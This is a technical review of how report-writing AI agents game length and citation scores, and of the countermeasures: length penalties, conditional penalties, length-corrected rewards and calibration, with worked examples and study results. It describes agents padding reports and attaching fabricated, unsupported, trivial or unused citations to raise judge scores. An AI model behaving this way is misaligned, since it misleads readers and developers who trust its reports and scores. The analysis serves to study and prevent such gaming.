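# Countermeasures against length and citation gaming in report-writing agents

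## How report-writing agents are scored, and how length and citations get gamed

A report-writing agent, or deep research agent, is a language model that takes a question, searches for sources, reads them and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one, and several research groups have released open versions. Checking every claim in thousands of these reports by hand would take too long, so developers rely on automatic scores and improve their agents by raising those scores.

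Some of these scores rise when a report gets longer without telling the reader more, or when it adds citations without resting on better evidence. Raising a score without raising the quality it stands for is called gaming. The term doesn't imply an intent to deceive, because training that reinforces whatever scored well will produce gaming without one.

### From question to cited report

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open agent of this kind in detail. At each step the model picks one of four actions: think, call a tool, answer or cite. Thinking adds notes to the context, the running text that the model reads before it writes its next word. A tool call runs a web search, opens a page or looks for paragraphs in research papers, then adds the results to the context. The model repeats these steps until it picks the answer action and writes the report. DR Tulu's citations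 point to specific snippets of retrieved text, whereas commercial agents typically give only a link.

Nothing in this loop ensures that a sentence is based on the source it cites. The model can draw on the retrieved pages, its own notes, or what it learned in its original training, and it generates citations as text, just like the rest of the report.

### Where the score acts

Developers can use report scores in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the model (called the policy) writes reports, each report receives a score (called the reward), and training updates the model to make high-scoring reports more likely. The second is selection, which leaves the model unchanged. Developers sample several drafts and keep the highest-scoring one, or they try several prompts and keep the one whose reports score best.

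For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with a key. A report has no key. Developers of chat models long relied on a reward model, a network fitted to human comparisons of answers, which outputs a single number. For reports they now often use a judge, a general language model that grades the text, and they give it a rubric, a weighted list of criteria usually written for that one question. In DR Tulu the judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is:

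score = sum of (weight × mark) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose the question is whether vitamin D prevents fractures in older people. The rubric might give weight 3 to reporting the main trials, weight 2 to explaining why guidelines disagree, and weight −1 to repetition. A report that earns full credit for the trials and half credit for the guidelines, but repeats itself, scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6. Without the repetition it would score 0.8.

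To turn such scores into training, Shao and colleagues use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. *DeepDiver* (2025), which describes a web-search agent, uses it as well. The policy writes several reports on the same question, and the group's average reward becomes the bar that each report has to clear. The distance above or below the bar, divided by the standard deviation of the group, is the report's advantage. With four reports it works out like this:

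| Report | Reward | Reward minus group average (0.5) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training makes text like A and B more likely and text like C and D less likely.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same value. If A beat B only because two paragraphs of general background happened to satisfy one more criterion, training reinforces those paragraphs as strongly as it reinforces A's findings.

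The other feature is the division by the standard deviation. Four reports of nearly equal merit, with rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, get advantages of about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so the training update is almost as strong as before. When reports are otherwise equal, a judge's slight preference for length can decide the direction of training.

### Padding, and four ways for a citation to fail

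Length gaming means padding a report with text that raises the score but tells the reader nothing useful. An agent can repeat the same finding in the summary, body and conclusion, or add definitions and caveats that would fit any report on the subject. Padding is awkward to penalize because a thorough report also needs room. The problem is not new. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention having seen optimized chat models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Training on rubrics can also make reports less concise.

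Citations can fail in four ways, listed here from the cheapest to detect to the most expensive:

1. **The source does not exist.** The link leads nowhere, or the reference names a paper that nobody wrote. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, list the hallucinated citation among the reasons why a finished manuscript need not contain a discovery.
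2. **The source exists but does not support the claim.** The page is real and often on the right subject, but it contradicts the sentence or is silent on the point.
3. **The source supports a trivial or copied claim.** The agent asserts only what cannot fail, such as a definition, or lifts a sentence from the retrieved page. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying as an example of how a policy can raise its citation precision, a measure of how far the citations given are relevant to their claims.
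4. **The source supports the claim but the agent never used it.** The model wrote from memory and then attached a page that happens to agree. A reader can verify the sentence, but cannot tell whether the agent would have written anything different had the page disagreed.

A lookup can detect a missing source. Detecting an unsupported claim requires comparing the sentence with its source, and detecting a trivial one requires judging whether the sentence was worth writing. Detecting an unused source requires evidence about how the agent arrived at its answer, because the finished text doesn't reliably show whether the agent used the source. Each check misses the failures that come after it. For example, a link checker will accept a real page on the wrong subject.

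How much a bad citation raises a report's score depends on who is grading. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two answers from search-equipped chat models, a simpler task than judging full reports. Voters favoured answers with more citations. For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. The number of irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. The researchers stress that the analysis is correlational, but a reward model fitted to votes like these could easily learn to reward citations that support nothing. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews, where a clear lead in the number of citations nearly decided the outcome, even when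 the text discussed each reference only briefly.

Researchers are less easily swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) gathered expert votes on answers to scientific questions and found that voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons and separated the total number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly they were spread over different sources. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the total number lowered it by 3.5 points.

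This may contradict Search Arena less than it appears to. Citing a new source raises both the citation count and the diversity of sources, so the penalty in the reanalysis falls mostly on citing the same few sources repeatedly.

The same study had four language models judge the same pairs. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the human voters did. One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the model judges, compared with 1.8 points with the humans. None of the models could open a source, so they would count an invented reference to one more paper as diversity.

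### Why an imperfect score invites this

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, expanding on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the top draft out of a hundred is probably good, but it probably also got lucky with the judge. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a draft's lead over the average that reflects real quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, a draft that scores two points above average is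 on average only one point better in quality.

That is disappointing but fairly harmless, since the higher-scoring draft is still the better choice. *Goodhart Taxonomy* ranks this effect as the most benign of its four types of Goodhart effect and the hardest to avoid. It becomes dangerous when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few drafts receive extremely inflated scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a thicker tail than quality does, score and quality can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring drafts.

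A policy can also exploit a consistent flaw in the score. For instance, if a judge gives credit for any extra paragraph on the topic, the policy learns to add such paragraphs on every question. Averaging over several judges reduces random scoring errors, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all the judges share.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other three terms describe ways this happens. In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the score, or on something connected to it, and breaks the score's link with the goal. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals that works against the measure.

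Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of these. In the extremal case, longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model therefore scores longer answers higher without limit, and the policy starts writing answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. In the causal case, informative answers merely tend to be long, so adding words raises the score without adding information, which is nearly the definition of padding. Gao and colleagues did not expect their own models to be capable of adversarial strategies, which padding does not require.

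Their experiment, on single-answer chat models, shows what happens when the pressure keeps rising. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. The team then optimized against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of *n* answers. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed the curve

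gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and everything after that point makes the answers worse. Regressional error of the simple kind cannot produce such a fall, because under it expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues put the decline down mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization before quality dropped.

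### The length effect in chat models

The best-known evidence on length comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from comparisons between answers and a policy is then trained to maximize the reward model's score. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that this training made answers longer on all three datasets it used: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversation). The study used Llama-7B, a small model that wrote single answers and did no searching.

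To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into 20-token bins by length and compared the model before and after training within each bin. They also trained a policy on length alone, using the reward 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|, which is highest when the answer hits a target length L. As a cruder comparison, they sampled eight answers from the model before reinforcement learning and kept the longest. The win rates below are against that same model.

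| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. A reward that did not depend on content performed about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets.

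Language models simulated the preferences behind the win rates, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these simulated preferences may themselves favour length. The length-only policy also did more than lengthen its answers. On WebGPT its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the standard penalty for straying from the starting model steered the policy away from repetitive filler and towards fuller description. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

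The problem came mostly from the reward model. The longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the time in the preference data, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models had trouble learning from most of the examples, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer.

Later work suggests that much of experts' apparent preference for length may be a preference for content. *SciArena* reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.334 in Search Arena. When Hou and colleagues controlled for unique content and for which model wrote the answer, the length effect in the SciArena votes was no longer distinguishable from zero, but it remained large in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons.

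Graders also differ in how strongly they prefer length. Skywork, the only one of the four judges in that study built as a reward model, had a negligible preference for it, so the flaw that Singhal and colleagues found is not inevitable. Gemma and Qwen, two general-purpose models, had a strong preference. An explicit instruction meant to counter length bias left at least 97% of the judges' decisions unchanged. This matters for report-writing agents because their rewards often come from general-purpose judges. DR Tulu's judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which Hou and colleagues did not test.

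The training algorithm can also encourage length. *OR Else* (2026) credits Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, with identifying a bias in the original optimization that can favour longer responses. An agent trained with the uncorrected method could therefore learn to write longer reports even if its judge does not favour them.

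## Penalties on length

The most direct way to discourage padding is to reduce the reward when a report runs long. Researchers have tried many versions of this, but mostly on systems other than report-writing agents. These include chat models that write single answers and reasoning models that write out their working before answering a mathematics or logic problem. In reasoning models, the penalty mainly shortens the working.

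### The forms a penalty takes

The plainest version charges the same price for every token:

reward = score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

Here λ is the penalty per 100 tokens. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used this formula to train a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Their values of λ don't carry over to other set-ups, because a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. A penalty of 8 per 100 tokens would far outweigh a rubric score that cannot exceed 1.

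A flat price also hits reports that are already short. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, avoid this with a free zone. WebSeer is a search agent that gives short answers and does not write reports. Its length penalty is:

- 0 up to a safe length;
- −(length − safe length) ÷ (hard limit − safe length) between the safe length and the hard limit;
- −1 beyond the hard limit.

An answer earns at most 1 for correctness, so an output past the limit loses everything it could have gained. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent, replaces the linear increase in the penalty with a logarithmic one. Once a successful run of n tokens exceeds an unpenalized allowance of N tokens, it earns 1 − α × ln(n ÷ N). Each doubling then reduces the reward by the same amount, so the penalty for each additional token falls as the output grows.

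*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepResearch, a training environment for report-writing agents with a soft length target of 6,000 characters and a hard cap of 15,000. These are about 2,000 and 5,000 tokens at three characters per token, the rough estimate the paper's software uses elsewhere. Most reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a collection of 866 reports from 19 families of agents, run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so the soft target falls well inside the normal range. The length penalty is off by default, and the developer chooses its maximum.

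The table compares these shapes using made-up settings. The flat penalty is 0.005 per 100 tokens, and the other shapes apply no penalty up to 2,000 tokens. Both ramps are linear and end at 5,000 tokens.

| Penalty | 1,500 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ramp, maximum penalty 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Ramp, maximum penalty 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
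| Logarithm, α = 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

A developer can also penalize the number of items, which is closer to what a penalty on surplus citations would do. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video. Their accuracy measure ignores synonyms, so an extra word never lowers the score and might match the human labels. The model learned to write long lists. Lian and colleagues then multiplied the accuracy reward by one of three factors whenever the model listed more words (n) than the human labels contained (m).

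| Factor | Value when m = 3 and n = 6 | Test score | Overlong lists? | Did the reward degrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | No | Yes |
| m ÷ n | 0.50 | 67.79 | No | No |
| log m ÷ log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | No | No |
| None | 1 | 68.39 | Yes | No |

Every factor stopped the long lists, and the test score fell by less than one point. The real harm may be even smaller, since the test uses the same kind of measure that the long lists had inflated. The logarithmic factor is the mildest in this example, but when the human labels contain a single word, log m is zero and any longer list scores zero. A bigger problem for reports is that nobody can supply m, because a question about vitamin D, for example, has no correct number of citations.

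### The exchange rate between length and quality

Any price per token sets an exchange rate between length and score. Suppose an agent can answer a question with a 3,000-token report that scores 0.70 or a 1,500-token report that scores 0.62. The two earn the same reward when the price per 100 tokens is

(0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (30 − 15) ≈ 0.0053

With a penalty of 0.004 per 100 tokens, the long report wins, scoring 0.58 after the penalty to the short one's 0.56. At 0.006, the short report wins by 0.53 to 0.52. The penalty is the same whatever the long report's extra 1,500 tokens contain, so the higher rate favors cutting them whether they are padding, such as general background that happened to satisfy a criterion, or a description of the one large trial that contradicts all the others.

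The other parts of the reward shift this threshold. In the environment that Terzolo and colleagues describe, the rubric score counts for 0.7 of the total, and citations, format and searching make up the rest. If the two reports differ only in their rubric scores, their total rewards differ by 0.056, and the threshold drops to about 0.0037.

A ramp's maximum penalty matters as much as its length limits. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens subtracts 0.033 per 100 tokens, about six times the original break-even rate. Few passages add that much to the score, so the soft target would work almost like a hard cap. With a maximum of 0.1, the longer report would still score higher.

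A good length penalty would exceed what padding adds to the score per token, but not what useful content adds. There may be no single penalty that does this across many questions. Suppose the example above is a narrow question and its extra 1,500 tokens are padding, which adds 0.0053 to the score per 100 tokens. On a broad question with twenty equally weighted criteria, 1,500 tokens of useful content might satisfy one more criterion, adding 0.05 to the score, or 0.0033 per 100 tokens. A penalty high enough to remove the padding from the narrow report would also remove the useful content from the broad one.

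A length penalty can also discourage reports that need to be long. *PACE* (2026) derives for reasoning models that if the penalty exceeds the reward for a correct solution, the model does better by giving up at once. The highest safe penalty per token is therefore inversely proportional to the length the problem requires. A report that scores 0.70 in 3,000 tokens keeps a positive reward up to a penalty of 0.023 per 100 tokens, while one that needs 10,000 tokens for the same score does so only up to 0.007. At a penalty of 0.01, the longer report would net −0.30, which is worse than the 0 a blank page would get. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty per reasoning step severely reduced a model's results on hard competition mathematics.

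Under GRPO, the length penalty's coefficient, λ, can also cancel out. *LEAD* (2026) shows this for a group of answers that are all correct. When every answer has the same score, only the length penalty separates them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes λ. For example, if four reports all score 0.65 and run to 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is 0.0001 or 0.01 per 100 tokens. A developer who sets a tiny penalty to be careful therefore still pushes the model towards shorter reports as strongly as a large penalty would whenever the judge's scores tie. Ties are most likely when a rubric has few criteria and coarse marks.

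### What the policy cuts

A length penalty puts a price on tokens without regard to their usefulness. Training therefore favours dropping whatever adds least to the rest of the reward for its length, and that need not be the padding. Here are three passages from an imaginary report on vitamin D and fractures, at a price of 0.005 per 100 tokens:

| Passage | Tokens | Adds to score | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
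| Results of the main trials | 600 | 0.30 | 0.030 | +0.270 |
| The same results repeated in the conclusion | 300 | 0.02 | 0.015 | +0.005 |
| Why the trials may not apply to frail patients | 200 | 0 | 0.010 | −0.010 |

If a rubric has no criterion for a caveat but the judge gives a little credit for repetition, training with a length penalty would cut the caveat but keep the repetition. A larger penalty would cut both. Lamparth and colleagues point out that length penalties discourage hedging, and their penalized chat model expressed more confidence as its answers got shorter.

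*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) raises the same problem for a model that generates search queries. Its reasoning may be short because the user's intent was obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Long reasoning may be repetitive, or may contain a necessary inference. The paper also warns against rewarding an exact target length, because the model can reach it through repetition. The length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues tried used such a target. For reports, a limit on excess length makes more sense than a target.

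Training can shorten a model's outputs even without a length penalty. In *BalCapRL* (2026), a model trained without one wrote shorter image captions than it had before training, possibly because a short caption leaves less room for mistakes. An upper limit on length did not fix this, but a lower limit of half the reference caption's length largely did. A report-writing agent could also learn to write less if its reward penalizes unsupported claims, since the safest report makes very few claims. Adding a length penalty would then leave the reports with even less content.

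The developer also has to decide which tokens to count. *FrogNano* counts everything the agent writes, including its reasoning and tool calls, but not the results the tools return. For a report-writing agent, this would penalize searching and thinking as well as prose. Penalizing only the length of the final report targets padding more directly.

### Collapse under a constant penalty

Reasoning models have shown a more dramatic failure, in which outputs shrink until the model no longer does the work that the task requires. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, reproduced it with a length reward from the developers of the Kimi models. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution receives

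length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

The length penalty gives the shortest solution +0.5 and the longest −0.5. Correct solutions receive this value in full, while wrong ones receive it only when it is negative. When Yuan and colleagues applied the penalty from the first step of training on logic puzzles, the solutions quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. They argue that a model may need long attempts, including wrong ones, to discover a strategy that works, and that the penalty discourages those attempts before the model has found one.

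Giving accuracy more weight does not reliably prevent a length penalty from collapsing it. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) tested a penalty of at most 1 against accuracy weights of 2 and 5. Accuracy fell to zero in both settings, even though at the higher weight a correct answer of maximum length would have netted 4 points, far more than a short wrong one.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) offers an explanation based on GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, none earns any reward for accuracy, so GRPO reinforces answers based on length alone, even when the differences are small. A report-writing agent could have the same problem early in training if all its drafts fail the demanding criteria and tie on the easy ones.

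To test the idea, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics for 1,200 steps. Correct answers always earned a bonus for brevity, while the researchers varied β, the weight of the length term on wrong answers. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the test problems, using 5,553 tokens on average.

| β | Accuracy after training | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
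| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse, and that removing it is necessary but not sufficient. These five runs are weak evidence for such a strict rule, because one of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed. The printed formula also subtracts β × (1 − length ÷ maximum) from a wrong answer, which penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, while the derivation assumes the opposite. The paper's wider comparison of 11 rewards is consistent with its conclusion, and rewards that used a yes-or-no length threshold stayed largely stable.

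Length penalties do not always cause collapse. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training runs at several penalty strengths that showed no sign of collapse and maintained accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The accuracy check used one attempt per problem at each checkpoint, so it would catch a collapse but could miss a modest decline.

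### Conditional and delayed penalties

Yuan and colleagues propose keeping the Kimi formula but restricting when it applies. Wrong solutions receive no length reward. Correct solutions lose reward only if they exceed the length of the shortest correct one by more than a set margin, which was 200 tokens in the logic experiment. The length reward also switches off whenever the model's accuracy drops more than five percentage points below its best so far.

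On logic puzzles, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Training | Average accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% | 2,632 |
| Kimi length reward, added in a later stage | 82% | 763 |
| Kimi length reward with the three conditions | 93% | 535 |

The 14-point gain in accuracy did not carry over to mathematics. In three mathematics set-ups, accuracy changed by less than two points (from 47.2% to 48.0%, from 43.0% to 42.9% and from 42.2% to 43.9%), while final lengths fell from 3,072 tokens to 1,700, from 840 to 670 and from 791 to 620. Removing the 200-token margin on the logic puzzles made solutions shorter still but lowered accuracy.

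The middle row of the table suggests that delaying the length penalty is enough to solve much of the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also finds that length penalties can harm a model that is still learning to reason, while appropriate length control helps one that has already learned.

Other methods adjust the length penalty during training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the penalty on correct answers by the share of attempts that succeed, so hard problems get a smaller penalty. *SmartThinker* (2026) recalculates the penalty for each group so that a correct answer never gets a negative advantage for length alone. Lee and colleagues tie their brevity bonus to the recent average length of correct answers and weaken it when accuracy drops. This cut tokens on their main mathematics test by 62%, with accuracy comparable to the original model's.

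All of these remedies depend on knowing which answers are correct. Yuan and colleagues limit their claims to tasks such as mathematics and logic for that reason, and note that open-ended writing may have no clear minimum length. For reports, a developer could instead use a rubric threshold and penalize length only when a report scores at least 0.60. But a plain deduction would then reward the policy for scoring just below the threshold. With a penalty of 0.005 per 100 tokens, a 3,000-token report that scores 0.61 drops to 0.46, while one of the same length that scores 0.59 keeps its full score.

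A brevity bonus given only to reports that pass the threshold avoids this, because passing never lowers a report's reward. The judge still determines which reports pass, so if padding helped a report over the threshold, training would reward the policy for keeping just enough padding to pass.

### Evidence closer to report writing

No published study appears to compare both the length and quality of reports from an agent trained with and without a length penalty. Terzolo and colleagues built a penalty into their environment but report no test of it. The closest evidence is from *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), which trained a model on general questions and tracked the length of its reasoning and final answers separately. Without a penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpret as gaming a reward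 that favoured longer responses. With the penalty, the two grew together and the answers were shorter. This comparison measured length, so it doesn't show that the shorter answers were better.

Report-writing agents can grow more verbose in the same way. The reward in *O-Researcher* (2026) weights a judge's assessment of report quality at 0.6 and tool use and format at 0.2 each. Average length rose steadily during training. The researchers attribute this to more detailed reports, but padding would also increase length.

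Some of the extra length does seem useful. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a report and then repeatedly expands it. When the researchers forced it to make between 0 and 15 expansions, scores for comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly 6 points before levelling off. After reinforcement learning, the agent usually stopped on its own after 6 to 15 expansions, close to the best range. A length penalty applied at a constant rate would discourage the early, useful expansions as much as the late ones. A penalty that started only above a certain length would spare the early ones, provided the developer knew roughly where the gains stop for each kind of question.

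## Rewards corrected or normalized for length

A length penalty subtracts reward for each token but leaves the reward model's preference for long answers in place. If developers removed that preference, they would not have to choose how much to subtract per token.

People use "length correction" and "length normalization" loosely for three different operations. A developer can change the reward so that length no longer influences it. An evaluator can compare two systems' answers as though they were equally long. A training algorithm can divide each answer's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by the answer's length. Only changing the reward affects which answers score well.

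### Comparing answers at equal length

Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins by length and compared those within each bin. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's chat answers with reference answers, also adjusts for length. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often the system would have won if its answers had been as long as the reference answers.

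Adjusting win rates for length can reverse the result of a comparison. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used the reward model GRM to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained a Llama chat model to prefer the best ones. They repeated this after subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character in an answer. The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, and answers became 28% shorter on average. Neither win rate shows whether the removed text was padding.

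Lamparth and colleagues point out that even the length-controlled win rate still changes with answer length, so a system could lose a comparison merely because its answers became longer or shorter.

An equal-length comparison could show that one 4,000-token report is better than another, but not whether the question needed 4,000 tokens. It also doesn't control for the number of citations, and citations can sway a judge too.

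### Removing length from the reward

*ODIN* (2024), an early method, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, that use the same internal features. Training pushes the first head's score to correlate with length and the second's not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second head.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the relationship between length and reward is not a straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, begins with an ordinary reward model that has learned to favour long answers. A small second network receives only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward model's score from it. The reward model then trains further on this loss:

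loss = preference loss + |correlation between the reward and the reward predicted from length|

The preference loss is low when the reward model ranks the answer people preferred above the other one. The second term is low when length no longer predicts the score. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can pick up any remaining length effect.

The curve that the small network learned rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases declining slightly. When the corrected reward model picked the best of eight answers from a Qwen model, the average length fell from 148 tokens to 125, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. ODIN's picks averaged 115 tokens, with a win rate of 71.4%. A curve learned from such short answers would be little use for reports of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a developer would have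 to fit a new one.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves the reward model unchanged. It takes a collection of answers with known lengths and rewards. To correct one answer's score, it fits a line through the rewards of answers with similar lengths, giving the most weight to the closest ones. This technique, locally weighted regression, can follow a curve as long as the curve changes slowly. The correction is then:

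corrected reward = original reward − reward predicted from length

*Mechanistic reward shaping*, which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, introduced, works inside the reward model. Just before the model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The method finds a direction p in the space of these lists that corresponds to wordiness, and removes it:

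corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far h points in that direction, and α sets the strength of the correction; α = 1 removes the direction completely. To find p, Fein and colleagues had a language model write correct answers to school mathematics problems and then expand them from an average of 171 words to 477. They took the average h of the wordy answers, subtracted the average h of the concise ones, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1.

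Each method depends on an assumption about length and quality.

| Method | What it removes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | The part of the reward that correlates with length | Better answers are not longer on average |
| FiMi-RM | Whatever a fitted curve can predict from length | As for ODIN, and the curve fits the lengths in use |
| Post-hoc calibration | The typical reward for answers of that length | Answers of every length are equally good on average |
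| Mechanistic reward shaping | One direction inside the reward model | The direction carries wordiness and little information about quality |

Mechanistic reward shaping has the least demanding goal. Fein and colleagues require only that wordiness not affect the reward when correctness stays the same, so the reward can still be related to length in general. The other methods assume that extra length adds no quality, which is doubtful for reports. AgentCPM-Report's drafts, for example, scored higher as the agent expanded them, up to a point. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether human preferences are independent of length, since people typically rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones.

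The methods also differ in how much access to the grader they need. ODIN and FiMi-RM retrain the reward model, and mechanistic reward shaping edits its internal numbers. A developer who uses a commercial language model as the judge, as DR Tulu's did, usually can't do either. Calibration needs only scores and lengths, so it is the easiest of the four to apply to a rubric score. All of these papers test their methods on chat answers and mathematics problems, not on reports with citations.

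### How a pooled correction can miss the bias

Calibration fits one curve to pooled answers from many questions, but GRPO and best-of-*n* selection compare reports only with others on the same question. A correction can therefore remove the correlation between length and reward across the pool while leaving or creating a length bias among reports on the same question.

Suppose a developer has two reports on a narrow question and two on a broad one. The broad question happens to have an easier rubric, so its reports score higher. The regression in this example is a single straight line.

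| Question | Tokens | Reward | Predicted from length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 | +0.02 |
| Narrow | 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| Broad | 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.58 | +0.06 |
| Broad | 4,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | −0.02 |

The correction reduces the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.93 to exactly zero. But on each question, the longer report goes from scoring 0.02 higher than the shorter one to scoring 0.08 lower. Most of the slope came from the difference between the two questions, and calibration penalized the longer report on each question for it. Under GRPO, training then reinforces the shorter report instead of the longer one.

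Calibration can also leave a length bias in place. Suppose the narrow question's reports score 0.50 and 0.60 and the broad question's score 0.45 and 0.55, with the longer report ahead by 0.10 on each question. The correlation between length and score across all four reports is zero, because the broad question's lower scores cancel the trend. The fitted line is therefore flat, so calibration subtracts the same amount from every score and the longer reports keep their leads.

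Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they re-evaluated calibration on five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small Llama model and selected the answer each reward model scored highest, with and without calibration. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the mean absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the mean absolute correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

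The table gives the average within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates against the answers the uncorrected reward model picked. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | After calibration | After reward shaping | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
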